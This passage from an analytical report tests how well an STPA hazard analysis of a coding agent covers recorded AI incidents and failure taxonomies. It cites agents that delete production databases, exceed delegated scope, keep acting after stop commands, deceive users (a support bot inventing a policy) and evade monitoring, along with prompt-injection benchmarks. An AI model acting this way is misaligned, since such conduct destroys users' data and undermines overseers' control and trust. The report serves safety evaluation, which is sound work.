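The audit describes each of these cases in the registry's terms, including which part of an agent system it involves and what triggers the failure, but does not run them. The registry distinguishes 12 parts, which it calls surfaces, including coding agents, memory stores and systems of several agents. Of InjecAgent's 1,054 cases, 434 resemble an enterprise assistant, 434 a browser agent and 186 a coding agent, so they cover three of the 12 surfaces. An attacker triggers the failure in every case.

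An agent could pass the whole InjecAgent benchmark and still delete a database during a code freeze, because no case gives it an ordinary task without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for such failures by varying the workload, the agent's permissions or the state of the system. InjecAgent's designers set out to test planted instructions, so the gap is a problem only for someone who treats a good score as evidence of general safety.

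Carlucci and colleagues' analysis of the coding agent has almost the opposite gap. It covers one surface, and none of the causes it links to the agent's own commands involves an attacker. Most of the registry's other 395 records concern attacks or weaknesses an attacker could use.

### The coding-agent analysis and the 12 modes

The same procedure works for an STPA if Wang and colleagues' failure modes replace the registry's surfaces. For each mode, the reader looks for a hazard or unsafe control action in the coding-agent analysis that describes it. A match is close if it covers the main part of the mode's definition and partial if it covers a smaller part. An archetype alone is not enough, because it gives a cause without a dangerous state or command. As before, H-1 (excess permissions) and H-4 (mismatched safeguards) are too broad to count alone.

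All the comparisons are retrospective, since Wang and colleagues copied the databases on 17 June 2026, the month in which Carlucci and colleagues published.

| Failure mode | Incidents (high autonomy) | Closest entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unclear role:** people do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it is acting | 88 (25) | None | The engineers know what the agent is, and it has no command for addressing anyone else |
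| **Unclear provenance:** people cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 (40) | None | H-2 concerns whether the company checks the output, not whether a reader can tell where it came from |
| **Limited visibility:** users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 (19) | Partial: H-3 | H-3 covers monitoring data that only automated tools have filtered, but not actions that the agent never displays |
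| **Insufficient control:** users cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 (36) | Partial: H-8 | H-8 covers a shutdown that does not work, but not a limit that the agent ignores |
| **Boundary violation:** the agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 261 (91) | Close: UCA-7.1 | The agent runs shell commands beyond the scope of its task |
| **Undetected failure:** nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 (38) | Close: H-2 | The company integrates the agent's output without effective checking |
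| **No timely intervention:** people can see the failure, but too late to stop it | 60 (54) | Close: H-6, UCA-4.3a | The agent works faster than people can step in, or they kill it too late |
| **Failed intervention or handoff:** an attempt to stop the agent, or to pass the task to a person, does not restore control | 42 (17) | Partial: UCA-6.3b | The agent writes code after a stop command, but no entry covers shell commands after a stop, or a failed handoff |
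| **No effective repair:** people cannot undo or correct the harm | 42 (20) | Partial: H-8 | H-8 covers rolling back the AI system, but not undoing harm to other people |
| **Behavioural drift:** over repeated use, the agent moves away from its role or from what the user wants | 56 (13) | None | The unsafe control actions concern single tasks |
| **Overextended authority:** permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 44 (28) | Close: UCA-3.1 | The engineer does not reduce permissions that exceed the task |
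| **Unhealthy dependency:** users come to rely on the agent for emotional support, judgement or tasks they used to manage | 54 (5) | None | No loss concerns the user's wellbeing, and over-trust appears only as a cause (archetype 2) |

Four modes have a close match, four have a partial match and four have none. Another reader might classify some of the partial matches as close matches or as no match. The two largest gaps, unclear role and unclear provenance, are less likely to come from vague categories, because these modes had the highest coding agreement of all (0.93 and 0.92).

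The close matches look better than they are. Wang and colleagues use five of the eight failures from the earlier comparisons as examples of their modes, and the coding-agent analysis did not fully match any of the five:

| Failure | Wang and colleagues' mode | Match for the mode | Grade for the failure itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Insufficient control | Partial | Omission inside the structure |
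| OpenClaw | Failed intervention | Partial | Omission inside the structure |
| AWS | Overextended authority | Close | Omission inside the structure |
| PocketOS | No timely intervention | Close | Omission inside the structure |
| Post about the Matplotlib maintainer | Boundary violation | Close | Outside the structure |

A mode is a broad category, so an entry can match it without explaining the cause of a particular failure or including the person harmed. Boundary violation, for example, includes an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional photograph. UCA-7.1 matches the same mode, but it concerns shell commands and would not have helped prevent that failure.

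### Which gaps come from a different kind of product

An analysis of a coding agent does not need to cover everything that can go wrong with a companion chatbot. If each mode assigned to an incident counts as one label, the four unmatched modes make up 45% of the labels for low-autonomy systems, which include most of the chatbots, and 22% for high-autonomy systems. A good part of the gap therefore comes from comparing the analysis with products outside its scope.

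Emotional dependency is the clearest case. Of the 54 dependency incidents, 49 were at low autonomy, and these typically involved a person who confided in a chatbot for weeks or months. The engineers in Carlucci and colleagues' company use the agent to write software, so it is reasonable for the analysis to leave out emotional harm. Lapsed supervision is more relevant to these engineers, and the analysis includes it among its causes.

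Behavioural drift also depends partly on the product. Carlucci and colleagues assume that information does not automatically carry over between sessions, which limits how far an agent can drift over weeks. That assumption would not suit an agent with a lasting memory or a long-running job. Wang and colleagues' example of drift is a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers kept persuading it to cut prices and give goods away until the business went broke.

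The other two gaps do apply to the coding agent. Most incidents of unclear role involve chatbots, such as those that posed as licensed therapists, but an agent that works alone can also mislead people about who is acting. A support agent at Cursor, which makes the code editor that PocketOS used, signed itself "Sam" and told customers about a policy that did not exist. The fake identities in the UK AI Security Institute's test are another example. The coding-agent analysis misses both because it includes no command for communicating with outsiders.

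Unclear provenance can also arise inside the company. In a class action, plaintiffs allege that GitHub Copilot reproduces open-source code without attribution or notice of the licence. If the company's agent did the same, an engineer could not tell whether the code was new or came with legal conditions. The company could then lose its legal standing (L-5), even if a reviewer had checked the code for security holes. An analyst could add an unsafe control action in which the agent copies code from a licensed source without identifying the source.

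Some other published analyses come closer to these modes. Tetteh and colleagues' analysis includes an unlogged model call, which could leave an engineer unable to trace a statement in a hazard report. Barrett and colleagues' entry on organisations that rely too heavily on an AI describes a form of dependency, although the dependent party is the organisation.

### Why a matched mode is not a prevented failure

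In the mapping, eight of the 12 modes (67%) have at least a partial match. The modes with a close match account for 517 of the 1,142 incident labels (45%). Neither figure measures the share of failures that the analysis would have prevented.

An incident can fall under more than one mode, so the 695 incidents carry 1,142 labels, about 1.6 each. If nobody could tell where a false statement came from and nobody noticed the error, the incident counts under both unclear provenance, which has no match, and undetected failure, which has a close match. The total doesn't show whether the matched part of an incident caused the harm.

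The recorded incidents are also a selective sample. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that an incident reaches a public database only if somebody detects the harm, recognises AI as the cause, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report and accepts it as relevant. Slow harm spread thinly over many people is less likely to pass all these steps than sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer. A deleted database is therefore more likely to be recorded than a gradual decline in the quality of code review, which is the kind of danger several of the coding-agent hazards describe.

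Even with a complete list of failures, we would need to know how often people used the systems to work out how often they fail. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of US conversations in which people told chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that the number of these conversations in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from roughly 60% to 33%. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12. Someone who looked only at the database would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous per conversation, when they were probably becoming safer.

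Mengesha and colleagues made these estimates by extending OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to other chatbots, and they rate their confidence in the estimates as medium. Most agents have no comparable figures. Nobody has published how many coding agents have access to a production database, for example, so 38 recorded accidents could reflect a high failure rate among a few agents or a very low one among millions. On the *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the public website for Kumar and colleagues' collection, Enkrypt AI says that the registry does not provide such rates and that its counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

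Prevention also depends on what a company does with the analysis. Identifying UCA-3.1 can prevent a failure only if the company then reduces the agent's permissions and the reduction works. Measuring a safeguard's effect would require comparing deployments that adopted it with similar ones that did not. Public records can't support that comparison, partly because successful safeguards are seldom reported.

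Public databases have especially poor coverage of agents that companies use internally, which is the setting Carlucci and colleagues analysed. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, provides a closer comparison. It assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The resulting catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 incidents in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR took 18 from its own capability tests and 24 from public documents, and participating companies shared two anonymously.

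The coding-agent analysis fits this catalogue fairly well. METR scores each incident for overreach, which corresponds to UCA-7.1, and for deception. Archetype 12, misleading feedback, covers deception as a reason the oversight function does not kill a harmful agent (UCA-4.1). At least 25 of the 44 incidents involve both overreach and deception. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

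However, this agreement is partly circular because 13 of the 44 incidents come from a document that Carlucci and colleagues also cite as a source. That document is Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its test results. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report.

Current law will not fill these gaps soon. Mengesha and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act requires some companies to notify authorities of serious incidents, but does not require the authorities to publish the reports. California's law covers only a few leading developers and only the most serious events, and it does not provide for public disclosure either. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organisations proposed that participating companies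 disclose certain agent failures and preserve detailed records of them.

The most useful addition to incident records for checking an STPA would be an account of the safeguards. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of agent misbehaviour to establish which safeguards were active at the time. Investigators could also record which command the agent gave, what information it had, who tried to intervene and when. A reader could then grade an incident by its unsafe control action and cause instead of by a broad failure mode.

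## What the matches and misses say about coverage

Comparing eight analyses with eight failures gives 64 pairs. Three more incidents have a grade for the coding-agent analysis only, which brings the total to 67. Each cell below gives the number of forward tests, followed by the number of retrospective fits.

| Failure | Full match | Hazard-only match | Omission inside the structure | Outside the structure |
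|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub leak, May 2025 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 3 |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 5 |
| Replit, July 2025 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 5 |
| AWS, December 2025 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 4 |
| Post about the Matplotlib maintainer, February 2026 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 3 |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 2 |
| Cline, February 2026 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
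| PocketOS, April 2026 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 6 / 1 |
| AISI's cyber test, July 2026 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 1 |
| Live database used as scratch space, July 2026 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Deletion through Windows junctions, September 2026 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| **Total** | **0 / 0** | **0 / 3** | **6 / 6** | **28 / 24** |

The 52 pairs outside the structure are less serious than they appear, because 31 of them come from four analyses whose subjects have little in common with the agents that failed. Those subjects are a question-answering system, a drone swarm, a hazard-analysis tool and data scientists who modify models.

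The coding-agent analysis by Carlucci and colleagues is better evidence because it covers a similar agent and has a grade for all eleven failures. It fully matches none of them, partly because the grading is strict. Eight are omissions inside its control structure, and three are outside it. Three of the eleven failures (AWS, OpenClaw and AISI's test) came close to a full match, so a lenient reader could count them as matches, though only one was in a forward test.

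### What the misses have in common

Several of the coding-agent analysis's misses involve a supplier that its diagram omits, such as Railway, Replit or OpenClaw's developers. In the GitHub leak, EchoLeak and the Cline case, the diagram omits the strangers who wrote the email and the issues that the agents read. It also omits the two maintainers and PocketOS's rental firms, who were victims.

Other misses occur because the analysts modelled a command too coarsely. The entries for "execute shell commands" do not separate choosing the wrong command from sending a reasonable command to the wrong place, and "chat commands" does not distinguish OpenClaw's emergency stop from ordinary messages.

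AWS fits this pattern least well because the main thing missing there is a cause that Amazon has not published. The pattern also comes from cases that were already graded, so testing it requires new failures.

### Three claims about completeness

Someone who calls an STPA complete could mean any of three things, and the procedure supports them unequally.

| Claim | What STPA's procedure provides | Cases that put the claim in doubt |
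|---|---|---|
| The analysts examined every command they listed | Four questions for each command and four classes of scenario for each unsafe control action | Replit, OpenClaw, PocketOS, the junctions |
| The analysts listed every relevant command and controller | A diagram that the analysts refine in stages, with no test for what is missing | EchoLeak, PocketOS, AISI's test |
| The analysts included every relevant loss | Advice to list stakeholders and what they value, with no test for who is missing | The Matplotlib post, AISI's test, PocketOS |

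STPA supports the claim about examination best, but unevenly. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) quotes a complaint that the step for unsafe control actions works well while the scenario step "feels ad-hoc". Thomas's sentence templates are meant to fix this. Even with his four classes of scenario, most omissions in the coding-agent analysis are causes or links to causes.

Some of those gaps may have appeared when a language model condensed the scenarios into archetypes. Tetteh and colleagues point out that hazard analysts examine the target system but never the tool that helps them do so. Checking the condensing step might have recovered some of the missing links. A reviewer could also have found the empty timing cell for shell commands without knowing about the Replit failure. Failures of examination are therefore fairly easy to find and repair.

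The claim about commands and controllers is different because it depends on what the diagram includes. The four questions cover every command in the diagram. A safety case also needs the diagram to include every command that can cause a loss that matters, and answering the questions doesn't show whether it does.

The *STPA Handbook* helps somewhat, because analysts start with an abstract diagram and add detail in stages. An analyst who added detail to the box marked "codebase" might have found a hosting provider. But the handbook advises including the parts of a system that designers have some control over, and it is unclear whether that covers suppliers. PocketOS could not change Railway's API, though it could have chosen another provider or kept a backup elsewhere.

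The handbook tells analysts to identify losses by starting from the stakeholders and what each one values. It adds that management, government regulations or customers may define the losses. A volunteer who maintains somebody else's software is none of these and would probably not be at the meeting where the losses are defined.

The handbook also asks analysts to document the losses they exclude. Carlucci and colleagues did this when they restricted their list to the developer and explained why. Copying their hazards into a safety case without that explanation would make it seem that the hazards cover every relevant loss, which Carlucci and colleagues never claimed.

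### Why a match with H-4 shows little

All eleven failures fit H-4, the hazard that the safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy. The grades exclude these matches. The main objection to counting them is that H-4 is too broad, though a defender of the analysis might call excluding them unfair.

The premise that H-4 would fit almost any failure is true, because whenever an agent does harm, its safeguards have not stopped it, and a reader can always call that a mismatch. The analysis links H-4 to 18 of its 22 unsafe control actions. Oddly, the 18 do not include leaving a model running while it produces harmful output (UCA-4.1), which seems a clear example of inadequate safeguards.

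The next premise is that a broad entry such as H-4 would have matched a failure whether or not the analysts had foreseen it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that H-4 matches 99% of the failures the analysts foresaw and 95% of those they did not. A match then multiplies the odds that they foresaw the failure by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so a reader who started at 50% would move to 51%. If a narrow entry matched 80% of foreseen failures and 5% of the others, a match would multiply the odds by 16 and move the same reader to 94%.

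The defender has a better reply to the argument's other assumption, that this breadth is a fault. The handbook recommends a short list of hazards, each general enough to cover technical failures, design errors and human mistakes. "Aircraft violate minimum separation" covers every possible cause, but radar can show whether it is happening, and the hazard does not include an aircraft running off a runway. H-4, however, is vague about the dangerous state as well as its causes. It comes close to the wording the handbook warns against, which says "unsafe" without specifying the condition to prevent.

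The objection therefore rules out H-4 as evidence of foresight, but H-4 can still be useful to an engineer. One of its constraints requires the company to detect a mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. AISI might have reconsidered open internet access sooner if it had applied that rule each time it tested a stronger model. The objection also doesn't apply to some other entries, such as the agent that writes code after a stop command, because they are specific enough that they could be proved wrong.

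### A stricter test

Under a better test of a match, an entry counts as evidence that the analysts found the danger only if the constraint derived from it would have blocked the event and the entry does not also match an unrelated event.

| Entry and failure | Would the constraint have blocked it? | Does the entry leave an unrelated event unmatched? |
|---|---|---|
| H-4 (mismatched safeguards) and PocketOS | Unclear, because the constraint names no safeguard | No. It also fits EchoLeak and the Matplotlib post |
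| UCA-7.1 (shell commands beyond the task) and Replit | Only if something other than the agent can tell what is beyond the task | Yes. It does not fit EchoLeak, though it fits most destructive shell commands |
| UCA-3.1 (excess permissions left in place) and AWS | Probably, if the narrower role could not delete the environment | Yes. Copilot needed its access for ordinary work |
| H-6 (agent outpaces its overseers) and PocketOS | Yes, if the company treats a delete request as safety-relevant | Yes. Cline had weeks to act on the report it received |
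| The flow rule proposed by Doshi and colleagues and the GitHub leak | Yes, if the labels are correct | Yes. No private data left the company in the Replit deletion |

H-6 covers this case better than the grades indicate. If an agent outpaces its overseers, the matching constraint requires the company to slow it down or hold back its output until they catch up. Holding the delete request for even an hour would have given PocketOS time to notice. PocketOS would still have needed software between the agent and Railway to hold the request, which the constraint does not specify.

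The flow rule has the clearest result, although that match is retrospective.

Applying this test to whole hazards could penalize good practice, because the handbook tells analysts not to write particular solutions into constraints at that early stage, in case they overlook better ones. The test is fairer for constraints that come from unsafe control actions and their scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues print constraints only for the hazards, so readers have to derive the others by inverting the entries.

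The reader has to choose the unrelated event before seeing the entry, because a reader who chooses it afterwards can make almost anything pass the test. A fair score would also have to include the length of the list along with the matches.

### Replies in STPA's defence

STPA is for design, not forecasting. An engineer can use it to write requirements, choose an architecture and plan tests, so a hazard that never causes an accident may still have been well worth listing. The grades already allow for this. But STPA's focus on design is a weaker defence of the misses, because an analysis that leaves out a controller also leaves out the requirements that involve it. For example, without Railway in the diagram, nobody would derive a rule that a provider must confirm deletions.

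STPA's developers also invite comparisons with real accidents. The handbook says STPA can reveal early the "unknown unknowns" that engineers previously found only in operation. It also says that in some cases where analysts had not been told about an accident, STPA was the only method that found the cause. Because such successes support STPA, failure in a fair comparison has to count against it to some extent.

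Nearly all of these papers are demonstrations, and even Carlucci and colleagues describe their findings as only one defensible application. The misses are therefore weak evidence of what a well-funded team with access to a company's systems would find. The papers also aren't evidence that such a team would find everything.

Mylius proposes a pilot inside an AI company that would help to settle the question of coverage. One or two people would analyse a threat, interview those who know the system and compare the scenarios they found with the risks the company had already identified. They would record the cost, the number of new scenarios and how serious these were. Comparing the results later with the company's incidents would test a real application of STPA instead of a published example.

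**Analysts are supposed to revise their models after incidents.** The handbook says the list of hazards can change as the work proceeds, and Mylius includes incident reports among the inputs to an STPA, which can confirm or cast doubt on the causes the analysts listed. If a safety case links each argument to an STPA entry, its authors can see which arguments to revise when an incident disproves an assumption.

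This is probably STPA's best practical defence, since once somebody has found a gap, the written structure makes it easy to see where in the analysis it lies. But revision starts after the harm and may address only the last incident. Adding the hosting provider to the analysis after PocketOS, for example, would not have caught the next database deletion, which used a different route.

**A miss may reflect poor practice.** Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, describe an audit that supports this reply. A talented engineering team had spent years applying STPA to a high-consequence government information system, with disappointing results. The auditors scored the work on 70 items drawn from the SAE standard, J3307:

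| Score | Meaning | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not addressed | 57 |
| 1 | Partially addressed | 10 |
| 2 | Mostly addressed | 1 |
| 3 | Fully addressed | 0 |
| N/A | Not applicable | 2 |

The team used STPA's vocabulary without carrying out most of the required activities. It had no experienced facilitator, no formal training and no plan for reviews and quality control. Thomas and Young note in the team's defence that the standard did not appear until March 2025. They contrast this work with a US Air Force project that took about one to two weeks to train people and apply STPA before flight-testing an aircraft flown by AI.

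Without the audit, the project's sponsors might have concluded that STPA does not work. The misses in the table could likewise come from poor analysis rather than from the method. However, Thomas helped develop STPA and Young created STPA-Sec, so both have an interest in finding that the team was at fault. And if every miss counts as poor practice, no result can count against the method. Scoring an analysis for quality before comparing it with incidents would avoid this problem. Carlucci and colleagues mention the standard but report no score against it.

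The standard, J3307, makes such scoring possible. SAE International says that it covers the terminology, steps, flow of activities and deliverables of an STPA, and that organisations can use it to show they have carried out an effective one. *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (MIT STAMP Workshop, 2025) distinguishes J3307, which sets out what an STPA requires, from its companion document J3187, which recommends how to do one.

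A good score would strongly support the claim that the analysts examined every command they listed, but would give weaker support to the other two claims. An auditor can check that a control structure exists and that each hazard leads to a loss, but needs to know the particular deployment to notice that the analysis omits a supplier or victim.

### What STECA and FRAM found

Carlucci and colleagues applied two other methods to the same generic company, which provides a further check on coverage. One of them, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is a method for finding gaps in a description of how an organisation is supposed to work. The team compiled that description from companies' safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards, and from current law, and found about 50 points where the resulting model was incomplete or inconsistent.

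Four duties had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on what the deployed model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The lack of a named owner for the risk summaries and incident reports is especially striking because California law requires both. The paper also identifies an executive who can authorise temporary deployment before a full audit, but nobody with a matching duty to scale a deployment back. It notes that companies may have assigned these duties internally without saying so publicly.

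The authors deliberately limited the STPA diagram to three controllers, and STPA's four questions could not reveal what the analysis missed as a result. They now suggest using STECA first, which would at least have identified a code reviewer as a controller for the STPA analyst to consider. It would not have added Railway or the maintainers, because all fifteen of STECA's controllers are inside the developer's organisation.

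Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for harm that arises while every control is working. They model activities instead of commands and examine what happens when ordinary variations in several activities combine. In what the authors call correlated drift, permission exceptions build up while staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything and leave review requirements unchanged as the volume of code grows. The same pressures lead to all three, and all three weaken the controls, so a problem that one control misses is more likely to get past the others too.

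Two other patterns concern code review. In the first, reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and may check whether the code does what the agent says instead of judging it independently. In the second, the agent's work becomes, over months, part of the tests and documentation that reviewers use to recognise mistakes, so a systematic error could become the standard for judging later code.

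An STPA could include some of this. The coding-agent analysis already has archetypes for staff who get used to warning signs and for controllers who trust an agent too much. But the four questions apply to one command at a time, so an analyst could fill in every cell and still overlook several small changes that are dangerous only together.

The FRAM findings also have limits. FRAM works best when analysts observe people at work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public descriptions. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it does not suit an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. The findings show that STPA left out plausible dangers, but not that those dangers have caused harm.

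### When detail looks like safety

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues regard STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, as a promising way to study AI in its social setting. But they argue that an analysis is valid only within the frame its authors choose, and that more detail increases the risk that people will assume a system is safe because it passed the analysis.

The paired cases support the claim about the frame. The coding-agent analysis is detailed but has no place for the Matplotlib maintainer, so more entries of the same kind would not have helped him. The cases do not show whether detail misleads the people who approve systems. Kroll and colleagues argue that it does, based on experience with other safety paperwork, which can become a ritual that reduces no risk, but they do not report a study of how readers respond to STPA results. An experiment could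 test this by giving one group of reviewers a short analysis and another group a long one, both missing the same controller, and seeing which group notices the omission.

Kroll and colleagues also explain that matches and misses carry different weight because a safety claim covers every foreseen state of the system and its surroundings. One counterexample can refute such a claim, but no number of successes can prove it. Even if every row of the table had been a match, the next failure could still have involved a supplier or bystander missing from the analysts' diagram. A safety case can make that risk easier to see by listing, next to its hazards, the suppliers, sources of text and affected people that the analysts considered but left out.
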